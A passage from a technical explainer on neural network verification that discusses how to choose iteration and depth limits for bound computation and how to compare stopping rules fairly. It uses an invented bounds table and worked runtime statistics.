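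Sweeping every depth on a ten-layer network with equal layers takes 285 matrix products per input, or about 6.3 full passes. For a one-off test of 100 images, running full back-substitution on all of them is faster. The sweep makes sense for verifying thousands of inputs on the same network at the same ε. If full back-substitution is too slow to run even on the trial inputs, the deepest limit that is practical to run has to serve as the reference, and which proofs a deeper limit would add remains unknown.

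Choosing an iteration limit for slope optimisation takes less work, because one long run covers all the shorter ones. The user runs 100 iterations on each trial input and records the iteration at which the verifier first proves the property. If five properties need 3, 5, 8, 12 and 70 iterations, a limit of 12 is enough to prove four of them, and proving the fifth requires a limit of 70. With auto_LiRPA, the user should first change the setting that starts saving the best bounds halfway through the run, because the halfway point depends on the limit. Inside branch and bound, each limit needs its own run, because different bounds lead to different splits.

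### How to compare stopping rules fairly

Published guidance on evaluating verifiers comes mainly from competition rules, and none of it seems to address stopping rules specifically. The most important precaution is to count proofs as well as measuring bounds. In this invented example, a property holds if the lower bound is above zero, and every upper bound is 6:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
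| Lower bound, property 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Lower bound, property 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound, property 3 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Lower bound, property 4 | −5.8 | −4.0 | −5.8 |
| Average width | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Properties proved | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rule B reduces the average width by an eighth compared with rule A but yields no new proofs. Rule C barely changes the average but doubles the number of proofs, because its one improvement is to a bound that decides whether a proof succeeds. Bound widths are still worth reporting because they show how close the failed proofs were and may affect which proofs succeed at another ε.

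A single number is not enough to summarize runtimes either. If 95 images take 1 second each and five take 200 seconds each, the median is 1 second, but the five slow images account for 91% of the total of 1,095 seconds. A stopping rule that halved the time for those five would cut the total by 46% and leave the median unchanged. GPUPoly's runtimes on robustly trained networks have a long tail of this kind. The median, 95th percentile, maximum and total together describe such runtimes much better than the median alone.

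A run that times out should be counted as taking at least the full time limit, as the Decima results illustrate. Reporting the time on problems that both rules solve also helps. Rankings can change with the time limit, so the number of proofs at several limits is more informative than the number at one.

Hardware and overheads can easily hide the effect of a stopping rule. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition ran all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, measured each tool's startup time and adjusted the time limits accordingly. If a program takes 5 seconds to start and a new rule cuts the calculation from 2 seconds to 1, the total time falls by only 14%. A comparison of two rules within one verifier should use the same machine and batch size for both.

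Everything else should also stay the same, including the images, ε, the relaxations and the starting slopes. Zelazny and colleagues followed this principle when they built DeepMIP on their own version of α-CROWN and used that version as the baseline, so the difference in results comes from the added method.

A fair comparison between the two kinds of rule requires both to do the same amount of work. If a convergence test uses an average of 23 iterations per problem, it should be compared with a fixed limit of 23 iterations for every problem. Repeating this at several tolerances and plotting the number of proofs against total runtime for both rules would show whether adapting the number of iterations to each problem helps at all budgets, some or none.
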